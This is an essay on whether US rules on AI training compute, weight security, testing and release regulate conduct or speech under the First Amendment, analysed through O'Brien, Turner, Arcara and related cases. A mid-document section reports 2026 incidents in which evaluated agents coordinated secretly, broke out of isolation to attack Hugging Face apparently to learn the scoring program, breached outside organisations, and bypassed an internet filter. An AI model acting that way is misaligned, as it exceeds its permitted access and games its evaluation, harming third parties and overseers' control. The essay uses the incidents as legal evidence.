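# Regulating AI Training, Compute and Deployment as Conduct Rather Than Speech

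## What the rules govern and what a court asks

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, but it does not stop the government from regulating what people do, even where a regulation makes some speech harder. A fire code, for example, applies to a bookshop just as it does to a bakery. If a safety rule for artificial intelligence restricts speech, it may have to pass a test that few laws pass. The test is milder, and sometimes there is none, if the rule restricts conduct and limits expression only as a by-product, which lawyers call an incidental burden.

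The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. California and New York have passed safety laws for the companies that develop them. Congress had not done so by December 2026, and the accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump that September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Opponents already have a constitutional objection, which they raised in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed.

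### From chips to release

A developer first needs computing power, or compute, which comes from tens of thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. Some developers build their own data centres, while others rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

The developer then uses the compute for a training run, which sets the model's weights. Weights are numbers, a trillion or more in some large models, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They start out random. A program feeds the model text cut into tokens (short pieces of words), has it predict each next token, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Engineers call this pretraining. In post-training, they adjust the weights further by rewarding good answers or correct solutions, which gives the model much of its manner, its tendency to refuse some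 requests, and its skill at long problems. People choose the data and the goals but not the individual weights. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the choices of data and goals are protected editorial judgments.

Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file can run the model (given enough chips) without paying for the training, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. Developers therefore protect the weights with access controls, encryption and monitoring.

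Before release, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test what the model can do. In red teaming, experts try to get the model to do something harmful, such as design a pathogen or break into a computer network, and record how far it gets.

A developer can release a model either as an online service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. With an online service, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and can filter requests, cut off users or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't take them back.

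### Counting compute

Laws on frontier models need some way to pick them out, and the American ones mostly do it by counting arithmetic. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and engineers write the total for a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The usual approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are, for this purpose, the weights. The six comes from the way training works. To process one token the model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, so another four. (In models that use only some of their weights for any given token, only the active ones count.) One trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens give 6 × 10^12 × 16.7 × 10^12, or almost exactly 10^26 operations. A model a fifth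 of that size would reach the same total on about 83 trillion tokens.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need close to 8,000 years for such a run, and about 29,000 of them together would need 100 days. A run of that size would be hard to do by accident or unnoticed.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to mark out the models they cover, as SB 1047 did. The figure has no special scientific standing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no finding in machine learning ties it to catastrophic risk; the drafters of SB 1047 wanted a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. They also show how the proxy slips. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outdid many frontier models at mathematics and coding while almost certainly falling below the line. And the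 count itself is open to argument. Does it include the compute that produced synthetic training data, or a stretch of training that crashed and had to start again? Post-training once took around 1 percent of the total, and by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. (SB 53 settles that last point, at least, by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run.)

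Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, defend the threshold by arguing that every threshold is arbitrary at the margin, including a speed limit of 65 miles an hour rather than 66. They would use compute as a first filter and then test the capabilities of models above the threshold. This seems the better policy argument, but the imperfect match between compute and capability could still hurt the government in court, because judges look at how well a law fits its purpose. The formula does help the government a good deal in another way, because the result does not depend on the content of the tokens, so a training run on sermons counts the same as an equally large run on protein sequences.

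### The questions in order

A judge who hears a free-speech challenge decides which test applies before weighing the law's merits, and that decision is a large part of the judge's work. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) describes the usual sequence.

A court first asks whether the government is regulating speech at all. Speech includes words, pictures, films and video games, making and distributing them, and selecting other people's expression for a compilation. It also includes expressive conduct, which is an act, such as burning a flag, meant to convey a message that onlookers are likely to understand. The person who claims that an act is expressive has to show it, as the Supreme Court said in *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), a case about protesters who wanted to sleep in parks near the White House. A developer who claimed that a training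 run was expressive conduct would therefore have the burden of proving it, and if the developer failed, the challenge would usually be over. Even when the government is regulating speech, some kinds, including fraud and defamation, get little or no protection.

If the law does restrict protected speech, the judge asks whether it does so because of content. A law is content-based if it applies because of what someone says, like a ban on political posters, and content-neutral if it applies regardless of what anyone says, like a limit on the size of all posters. A law with neutral wording can still be content-based in its design or purpose. Suppose officials disliked the politics of one company's chatbot and set a compute limit just low enough to cover it. A court that found out the reason would treat the limit as content-based, even though the text referred only to an amount of compute.

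The answers point to one of three levels of review.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass, and courts generally apply it to content-based laws. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, such as national security, and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. The government rarely succeeds, but it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups, even as applied to people who wanted to give those groups expert advice.

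Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must still justify the law, but its interest only has to be important. The law doesn't have to be the least restrictive option, as long as it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts apply this test to content-neutral limits on speech and, in a four-part version called the O'Brien test, to laws regulating partly expressive conduct.

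At both of these levels the government must show that the harm is real and not conjectural, which could be the hard part for AI. AP notes that models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that the incidents that leading laboratories had recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. A government lawyer defending a rule about biological weapons would have to rely on test results and expert forecasts.

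Rational-basis review is the most lenient standard. The law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and the challenger must rule out every reasonable ground on which the legislature might have acted. The legislature needs no evidence. The Supreme Court described the test in roughly these terms in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a dispute over cable television. For a regulator who acts before a disaster, it is far easier to offer a reasonable account of a possible danger than to prove one, and this is the main reason to dispute whether a rule regulates conduct or speech.

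A challenger can also choose between two kinds of challenge. In a facial challenge, which judges disfavour, the challenger asks the court to strike down the law. In an as-applied challenge, the challenger asks the court only to stop the government from enforcing the law against them. An AI rule could be valid for nearly every developer and still be invalid as applied to one.

### Five example rules

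The following rules are illustrations. No legislature has enacted them in this form, though each has relatives among real laws and bills.

1. The training cap: nobody may carry out a training run above 10^26 operations without a licence.
2. The security duty: developers must protect the weights of their frontier models from theft.
3. The testing duty: developers must admit outside evaluators before release and report the results.
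4. The release rule: nobody may release to the public a model that has been shown to give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
5. The identification rule: cloud providers must establish who their large customers are.

The training cap goes furthest beyond existing law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act attach duties to a training run of that size but do not forbid it. The closest federal licensing bill is the MONITOR Act. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but not before the developer trains one. A licence requirement also raises the problem of prior restraint, which means government orders or permits that stop expression before it happens. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Homeland Security Department order the operator of a very large system to slow it or shut it down after an incident,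 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The closest match to the security duty is in SB 53, which requires large developers to publicly describe how they secure unreleased weights. The testing duty resembles Illinois's SB 315, which would have independent auditors check each year whether developers follow their own safety plans, but the testing duty applies to a single model before it is released. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor had signed SB 315, expected it to be the first state law of its kind.

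The release rule depends on a capability trigger, which imposes a legal duty once someone has shown that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill with a narrow trigger. As Baker Botts summarises the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

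The Commerce Department proposed a version of the identification rule for foreign customers in 2024. Banks call this practice know-your-customer, or KYC. SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that supply compute, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

### The conduct argument and the objection

The case for treating all five rules as regulations of conduct is that each governs something a company does: running chips, guarding a file, letting testers in, shipping a product or renting out machines. Each applies regardless of what the company believes or wants to say, and the harm it addresses doesn't depend on a message persuading anyone. A stolen weights file, for example, is dangerous because of what the thief can do by running it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 essay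 defending SB 1047, argues that no human writes a model's weights and hardly anyone can read them, so a rule restricting their transfer targets their function. The essay compares such rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which nobody thinks unconstitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. On this view, the rules face intermediate scrutiny at most, and preventing mass casualties is clearly an important government interest.

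The Lawfare essay defends this argument but concedes that courts would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. It also concedes that a regulator who rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them would probably fail even the milder test.

The main objection is that a legislature cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it conduct. The leading authority is now the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and defended the ban as a regulation of treatment. The lower courts agreed and applied rational-basis review. Eight justices disagreed, at least where the treatment consisted entirely of talk. "The First Amendment is no word game," Justice Gorsuch wrote, and the test is whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand. NetChoice's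 *SCOTUS to Colorado*, a commentary from a technology trade group, treats the ruling as a warning that applies well beyond counselling. A critic of AI rules can likewise argue that regulators use "deployment" to mean publishing and "training" to mean preparing something to publish.

The principle is sound, but it applies to developers too. A training run does not become expression because a company's lawyers call it that, any more than therapy becomes conduct because Colorado says so. A court has to look at the activity itself. Kaley Chiles, the counsellor in that case, only talked, whereas a cloud provider that checks a customer's identity or a developer that secures a server is doing something quite different. The release rule is much more open to challenge as a restriction on speech, because evaluators often decide whether a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon by reading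 what the model wrote.

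## The O'Brien test of 1968 and limits on training runs

On 31 March 1966, David O'Brien and three companions burned their draft cards on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. O'Brien told FBI agents that he had acted because of his beliefs, knowing it was a crime. At his trial, he told the jury that he wanted other people to reconsider the draft and the armed forces. He was convicted, and his appeal produced the test that courts still use when a law regulates an act that is partly speech. The training cap would probably face this test if a training run has any expressive element.

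### The draft card

Federal law had long punished anyone who forged or altered a draft certificate. In 1965 Congress extended the law to anyone who knowingly destroyed or mutilated one. A regulation already required men to carry the certificate at all times, so the appeals court in O'Brien's case concluded that the amendment served only to single out protesters, and held it unconstitutional. But the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the amendment by seven votes to one in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968).

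Chief Justice Warren pointed out that the amendment applied to a card destroyed in private as much as to one burned before a crowd. He compared it to a law against destroying driving licences. He also refused to accept that any act becomes speech whenever the person doing it means to express an idea. But he was willing to assume that the burning had enough of a message in it to bring in the First Amendment, and asked what the government must then show. A law that limits expression incidentally is valid if:

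1. it is within the government's constitutional power;
2. it furthers an important or substantial government interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression; and
4. the limit on expression is no greater than the interest requires.

The government wanted draft cards preserved for administrative reasons. The card let a man prove on the spot that he had registered. It carried his number and his draft board's address, which made his file easier to find, and reminded him to report a change of address. Destroying cards also made forgeries harder to trace. The Court thought these reasons sufficient, because the country needed an efficient way to raise armies and O'Brien had made his card unavailable for all these uses.

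O'Brien argued that the real purpose was to silence opponents of the war, and he had some evidence. The Senate committee's report complained of the "defiant destruction" of cards by "dissident persons", and the House, where only two members spoke on the amendment, passed the bill by 393 votes to 1. The Supreme Court declined to strike down an otherwise valid law because of what a few legislators had said about it. Congress could simply pass the same text again after a wiser speech. (The Court added that both committees had tied their concern to the smooth running of the draft.)

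### When the test applies

Warren only assumed that the burning was expressive, so he left open how to decide whether conduct is expressive. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Spence v. Washington* (1974). In May 1970, days after American forces entered Cambodia and students died at Kent State University, a college student in Seattle hung his own flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. The state prosecuted him for attaching something to the flag. The Court held that his act was expressive because he meant to convey a particular message and people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it. The timing mattered, and the justices remarked that a few years later the same display might have looked merely bizarre.

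A training run fits this description badly because it happens inside a data centre, and watching the chips would not reveal the developer's views. Developers have other arguments for treating training as expression. If they all failed, the challenge would probably fail too, under *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). The analysis below assumes that one of them succeeds in part, to show what O'Brien would require.

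Courts do not always apply the O'Brien test to expressive acts, however. Gregory Lee Johnson burned an American flag outside Dallas City Hall in 1984, during the Republican convention, and received a year in prison and a $2,000 fine. The law he broke forbade mistreating a flag in a way that the person knows will seriously offend onlookers. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the state's interest was related to suppressing expression. The O'Brien test would apply only if it was not; otherwise, Texas would have to meet a much harder standard.

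Texas claimed two interests: preventing breaches of the peace and preserving the flag as a symbol of national unity. The Court set the first aside because nobody had disturbed the peace or come close to it. On the second, it said that burning a flag threatens the symbol only if the burning communicates something. Burning a worn-out flag to dispose of it was not a crime in Texas. Because the second interest depended on what the burning communicated, the O'Brien test did not apply, and Texas lost.

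O'Brien and Johnson each burned an object in protest, a draft card and an American flag. The government wanted draft cards kept intact because officials used them, whereas Texas wanted to protect what the flag meant.

### How much evidence the government needs

In O'Brien, the Court required very little proof. It listed the uses of a draft card and did not ask how many burned cards had delayed anyone's induction. Two later rulings on cable television require more proof, and they matter more for a rule based on forecasts.

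In 1992 Congress ordered cable companies to carry local broadcast stations and required larger systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for them. Congress feared that cable companies would drop the stations, take their advertising and leave less to watch for the 40 percent of households without cable. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that these "must-carry" rules were content-neutral and applied the O'Brien test. It also relaxed the test's fourth part, so that a law may burden somewhat more speech than necessary, but not substantially more.

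Four of the justices then said the government had to show that the harm was real, not conjectural, and that the law would relieve it in a direct and material way. The government had a 1988 survey in which about 20 percent of cable systems reported having dropped or refused a local station at least once. But the survey did not record for how long, and the government had no evidence that any station had gone bankrupt, cut its operations or lost serious revenue as a result. The Court sent the case back.

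The parties spent another 18 months gathering tens of thousands of pages of evidence. Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court then upheld the rules in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997). Some of the evidence still weighed against them, but the majority held that a judge should decide only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether it was right. It said that this deference is especially important when an industry is changing fast.

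The two rulings have opposing implications for AI. A legislature can act on a prediction, but it must have evidence for each step of the prediction, including that the event it fears would cause the damage.

### Power and interest

Congress could probably enact the training cap under its power over interstate commerce, since developers buy chips, rent computers and sell access to models across state lines. A state doesn't need a power listed in the Constitution, because states have general authority to protect health and safety. But Congress can override a state's law, and a state has limited authority over a run in another state's data centre. If a developer can avoid California's cap by moving the run to Texas, a court may also doubt that the cap reduces the danger much.

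Lawfare's essay on SB 1047 notes that the Supreme Court has counted a broad range of government interests as substantial, including access to television and the prevention of petty crime. Preventing mass casualties plainly qualifies in the abstract. After the cable cases, the government must also show that the danger is real and that training runs are connected to it, which is harder.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating software, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the attack to a swarm of agents taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skill. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200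 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an agent bypassed a filter on internet access during training in September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work on its most capable models.

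These incidents support the government's case because the harm did not depend on an audience. The break-in at Hugging Face would have happened even if no one had read anything the agents produced. The incidents also happened before the developer released anything, so they are evidence against the claim that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody publishes it.

These incidents are weaker evidence for a cap on training compute. The July incidents happened in testing, which a developer can do long after the training run is over. The September incident happened in training, but the known damage was slight. The risk also arises only in post-training, when developers let the model act, because during pretraining the model has no tools to reach an outside system. A cap on total operations counts both stages together. In all of these cases the immediate problem was a failure of isolation, and nobody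 has shown that such failures result from the size of a run.

A judge who followed the 1994 opinion closely could say that the government has proved the accident but not its connection to 10^26 operations. Under the 1997 opinion, the government has a decent reply: a legislature could reasonably infer that larger runs tend to produce more capable agents, and that more capable agents are harder to contain. Some of the evidence for that inference can come after the law passes. The Supreme Court relied partly on material that the parties gathered after Congress enacted must-carry, so a state that adopted a cap in 2025 could defend it with the incidents of 2026.

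The deference may depend on who sets the cap, though. The opinion defers to Congress, partly out of respect for its authority to legislate for the nation, and says that agencies get less deference. Whether a state legislature gets as much as Congress is debatable.

### Accidents, theft and what models say

Two versions of the training cap could be identical except for the findings at the top. In one, the findings are that very large runs have produced agents that broke out of their test environments, and that the finished weights are worth stealing. In the other, they are that very large models will flood the country with falsehoods and tell people what to think about elections.

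The first cap resembles the draft-card law. An agent that breaks into a server, or a thief who runs a stolen model, does damage regardless of what the developer believes. The second cap has the same problem as Texas's flag-burning law. Falsehoods do harm only if people read and believe them, so the government's interest concerns expression and the O'Brien test no longer applies, even though the law's operative text refers only to arithmetic.

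The government's interest in preventing biological weapons is harder to classify. If the fear is that a model will run laboratory equipment by itself, the interest resembles the one in preventing accidents. If the fear is that it will explain to a person how to make a pathogen, the harm depends on someone reading that information, and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) suggests that a court would then apply a more demanding test than O'Brien. A legislature that wants O'Brien review for its training cap would do better to justify the cap by the risks of loss of control and theft.

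A law capping training runs might cite both accidents and falsehoods as reasons for the cap. In a footnote in *Spence*, the Supreme Court explained that *O'Brien* did not apply because the state's interest concerned expression and the evidence supported no interest unrelated to expression. That implies that one well-supported interest in preventing accidents might be enough to keep the cap under *O'Brien*. But the government would have to prove that interest, and a judge who had read the law's findings about falsehoods might well suspect that preventing accidents was an afterthought.

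Under O'Brien's rule on motives, a senator's speech about biased chatbots would probably not invalidate a cap on training runs. But judges do consider what a law covers and how government lawyers justify it. The Supreme Court paid close attention to the words "seriously offend" in the Texas statute, and it examined the must-carry law's findings, design and operation before accepting that the law was neutral. A developer who suspects retaliation should therefore look for evidence in the cap itself, such as an exemption for models that an official considers politically balanced.

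### Tailoring a number

The fourth part of the test causes the cap the most trouble, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. Engineers find better training methods and better data. Suppose that this efficiency improves threefold a year, so that after t years the operations needed for the same capability are

operations needed = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

The chips in the table run at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

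| Years after enactment | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

After two years, a developer can train the model that the legislature was worried about with a ninth of the original compute and no licence. A training run just under the cap would be equivalent to almost 9 × 10^26 operations at the old efficiency. A company that wants to use 2 × 10^26 operations to forecast the weather still has to apply for a licence.

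If the cap stays fixed, a growing number of dangerous models will escape it. The legislature could divide the cap by three every year to keep up, but by the second year anyone training on about 3,200 chips for 100 days would need a licence. Many of those people would be training nothing dangerous, and the cap would burden more harmless models as it fell. This is the most serious objection to the cap under O'Brien, and the legislature could not remove it by choosing a different number.

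The cap may still survive this objection. The government can first reply that intermediate scrutiny does not require a perfect fit. If dangerous abilities tend to appear in the largest runs first, a cap that catches only those runs makes the public safer than no cap. By the time a rival can reproduce a model with a ninth of the compute, evaluators have had two years to study the original and others have had the same time to prepare their defences. On this account, the cap is meant to catch new capabilities, so it matters little that smaller runs can later reproduce old ones.

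That reply works only for some interests. If the purpose is to give society time to adapt to more capable hacking agents, two years has some value. If the purpose is to prevent anyone from ever training a model that can design a pathogen, a cap that stops working after a year or two does little to achieve it. In the cable litigation, the Supreme Court let Congress regulate cable and leave out rival systems, such as satellite dishes shared by an apartment block, because there was no sign that those systems posed the same threat to broadcasters. A small, efficient model with the same dangerous ability as a large one, however, poses the same threat.

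The objection about harmless large models is weaker than it looks because the O'Brien test considers only burdens on speech. A weather company that waits a month for a licence loses money, but it is hard to say what speech the delay prevented. Training runs for general-purpose language models have the best claim to be expressive, and the cap is aimed at those runs. The strongest complaint would come from a developer training a large, harmless model for an expressive purpose, perhaps on poetry, but there can't be many such runs above 10^26 operations.

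The Supreme Court decided the tailoring question in 1997 on figures like these. The evidence showed that 94.5 percent of cable systems had not had to drop any programming to make room for local stations, and that the rest had dropped an average of 1.22 services each. Must-carry did protect some stations that would have survived anyway, but the Court found that such cases were not common enough to make the rules substantially too broad. A government defending the training cap would want similar figures: how many runs needed a licence, how long applicants waited, how many it refused, and how many of those runs turned out to be harmless. It could defend the cap fairly easily if it had granted 38 of 40 applications within a month, but if it had granted only four, it would need extremely good reasons for refusing the other 36.

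Both sides in a court challenge would draw most of their arguments from the published debate over compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers as companies than regulate their models one at a time, and a challenger could present that as a better-fitting alternative. Weil, Arnold and colleagues favour using compute as a first filter, followed by tests of capability, which is much easier to defend in court than a bare cap on compute. A developer whose run exceeds the threshold could still proceed by showing that the planned model lacks dangerous abilities or that the run gives it no access to outside systems. Lawfare describes a similar mechanism in SB 1047, under which a developer could either certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities or take precautions against their misuse.

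A challenger would also propose rules that don't limit the amount of training. The government could require developers to isolate their agents properly, to secure the weights, or only to report large runs, which is closer to what California and New York do. In 1997 the Supreme Court considered each of the cable companies' alternatives, including subsidies for broadcasters and a switch that would let viewers change between cable and an aerial, and found them all inadequate. It also said that it would not reject Congress's choice merely because an alternative was marginally less intrusive on speech. But an isolation rule is more than marginally less intrusive than a ban, and it directly addresses what went wrong in the incidents of 2026. The government would do best to make isolation and security the conditions of the licence. Runs above the cap would then require these precautions, and a developer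 who took them could train.

A licence with no stated conditions is much harder to justify. Letting an official refuse a training run for any reason would bring in the law of prior restraint, and the government could not explain how an unexplained refusal prevents accidents. Lawfare accepts that a related tactic, deliberately setting safety standards so high that no developer can meet them, would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

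Justice Harlan joined the majority in O'Brien but added a qualification that developers would be sure to quote. He thought a law might satisfy all four parts of the test and still raise a First Amendment problem if it entirely prevented a speaker from reaching a significant audience that the speaker had no other lawful way to reach. O'Brien could have denounced the draft in many other ways. A developer refused a licence can also publish its opinions and train a smaller model, which after two years of progress might be as good as the one it first planned. The efficiency gains that weaken the government's case on tailoring would also make it harder for the developer to claim that the cap had silenced it.

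## Rules on the inputs of speech, 1983–1986, and limits on compute

The First Amendment sometimes protects the materials of speech, even though buying them expresses nothing, because a government could silence a newspaper by cutting off its ink as well as by censoring its articles. A developer who cannot show that a training run is expressive may therefore still have an argument against limits on the chips and electricity it needs. Two rulings mark out when this protection applies, one that a newspaper company won in 1983 and one that a bookshop lost in 1986.

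### The ink tax

Minnesota's 1967 general sales tax exempted newspapers. In 1971 the legislature kept that exemption but put a separate use tax on the paper and ink used in publications. The state normally taxed finished goods but not their components, and paper and ink for publications became the only exception. From 1974 each publication could use $100,000 worth of paper and ink a year tax-free, which saved it $4,000.

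Few publishers then paid the tax. Only 11 owed it in 1974, on 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid 68 percent of what the state collected, $608,634 of $893,355. At a rate of 4 percent, that implies about $15 million worth of paper and ink. The next year, the tax applied to 16 of 374 papers. The company sued for a refund.

In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on paper and ink both because it singled out the press and because, within the press, it fell on a few large papers. Justice O'Connor explained that a general tax is less of a threat to newspapers, because legislators who wanted to use it against them would have to impose the same burden on everyone else. A special tax removes that protection. Minnesota could therefore keep its tax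 only if it was necessary to achieve an overriding interest. The need for revenue did not justify it, because the state could have taxed businesses generally.

The Court said that a law can violate the First Amendment without a bad motive, and it did not accuse Minnesota of trying to punish anyone. Minnesota had no history like Louisiana's in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936). Louisiana had taxed the advertising of newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000, nearly all of which opposed Senator Huey Long. Long and the governor sent legislators a circular calling it "a tax on lying".

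Minnesota argued that the company paid less under this tax than it would have paid under the ordinary sales tax, and Justice Rehnquist set out the calculation in his dissent. The majority replied that judges are poor at comparing tax burdens, and that a legislature that can tax the press separately can raise the rate later. The threat of an increase might be enough to make an editor careful. A rule that applies only to speakers may therefore be struck down even if it costs them very little.

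### The bookshop in Kenmore

In the autumn of 1982, an undercover deputy sheriff visited the Village Books and News Store, an adult bookshop in Kenmore, New York. He saw customers engaged in sexual acts in view of the proprietor, and on at least four occasions men offered him sex for money. State health law required a court to close for a year any building used for prostitution or lewdness. The owners objected that this would stop them selling books. New York's highest court agreed, applying the O'Brien test and finding that an order against the sexual activity could have worked as well without closing the shop.

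The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). David O'Brien had at least had a message when he burned his draft card, Chief Justice Burger wrote, and the shop's customers had none. The O'Brien test therefore had no relevance, and neither did any other First Amendment test. Almost every penalty makes speech harder for somebody. A person who pays damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison can't give speeches in the park. Burger said that the Court had examined such burdens in only two situations:

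1. the conduct that drew the penalty had a significant expressive element, as in O'Brien's case; or
2. the law applied to something non-expressive but inevitably singled out people engaged in expression, as the ink tax did.

Justice O'Connor, who had written the ink-tax opinion, joined the majority and wrote a short concurrence. She thought it absurd to run a First Amendment analysis every time the police arrest a newscaster for a traffic offence. But she said the First Amendment would apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext to close a shop because of its books. In a footnote, the majority treated pretext as a possible claim of selective prosecution. The owners would have had to prove that claim, and they had not raised it at trial.

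Justice Blackmun, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the Constitution forbids laws that abridge speech, not only laws aimed at speech. The Court had earlier refused to let cities use littering laws against people handing out leaflets, even though those laws were not aimed at speech. He wrote that New York could have arrested the customers, and should have had to show that nothing short of closing the shop would work. He also found it odd that the majority's theory would have given the shop more protection if its books had incited the customers.

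The same oddity arises with AI. A developer whose agents break into servers has less constitutional protection than one whose model persuades people to do it. That seems less strange than Blackmun suggested, since persuasion is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects. His complaint about severity is harder to dismiss. If a state shuts down a data centre for a month because its generators break pollution rules, and a training run stops halfway, the developer has no First Amendment claim under *Arcara*, however much the delay costs. The majority noted that the bookseller could move to another address, which would be harder for a developer with 29,000 chips, but it said its conclusion did not depend on that.

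### Money, tattoos and recordings

Courts have been much more protective where a law restricts a step people take in order to speak. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court reviewed a federal law that capped a person's spending for or against a particular candidate at $1,000 a year. An appeals court had treated spending as conduct and applied the O'Brien test. The Supreme Court disagreed, because reaching a large audience costs money. It struck down the spending limit but upheld separate limits on gifts to candidates. It compared the spending limit to telling a driver that he may go as far as he likes on a single tank of petrol. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court extended the protection to corporations' independent spending on elections and observed that a government can suppress speech at different points in its production.

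Appeals courts have applied similar reasoning to the making of images and recordings. Hermosa Beach, California, banned tattoo parlours. In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the First Amendment protects the process of tattooing as fully as the finished tattoo. The city had an interest in clean needles, but it could regulate hygiene without banning the trade. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the American Civil Liberties Union wanted to record police officers working in public, and it challenged an Illinois law that made it a crime to record a conversation without everyone's consent. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that a right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid making one, and it blocked the state from prosecuting the group.

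A developer would rely heavily on these cases, because a cap of 10^26 operations looks rather like the tank of petrol, and training looks like a step in producing text.

But each of those laws applied to an activity with an obvious expressive product. The limit in *Buckley* applied to money spent on messages about a candidate. An income tax raises no problem under *Buckley*, even though it also leaves people with less to spend on political advertisements. Advertisements, tattoos and recordings of police officers are plainly expressive, whereas people dispute whether a file of weights is. A developer would therefore have to establish a connection to expression before these cases could help.

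The government would answer with *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019). Santa Monica barred rental websites from completing bookings for homes not on the city's register. The law let the websites leave the listings up, but HomeAway and Airbnb argued that it would in practice force them to take down listings, which are speech. The Ninth Circuit held that the law regulated bookings, which are non-expressive conduct, and did not single out people engaged in expression.

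A law that bars cloud providers from renting out computers for an unlicensed training run also regulates a transaction. The comparison is limited because nobody needs a holiday flat in order to publish. If a city banned the rental of printing presses, it could not save the ban by calling it a rule on bookings. Since the Ninth Circuit covers California, a developer there could cite *Anderson* to argue that compute is more like a tattoo needle, and the state could cite *HomeAway* to argue that it is more like a holiday flat.

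### Three limits on compute

Suppose first that a state is short of electricity and limits every data centre to 20 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a data centre can run about 14,000 chips. The 100-day training run described earlier would take about 200 days at a single site. The limit would slow down a bank's computers in the same way.

States have not gone that far, but they have begun to regulate data centres as heavy users of power and water. In May 2026, Florida passed a law that requires its utility regulator to make large electricity customers pay the full cost of serving them. California's governor signed seven data-centre bills that September, including some on electricity rates and water use. According to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*, industry groups complained that the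 state had singled out data centres from other heavy users out of hostility to AI.

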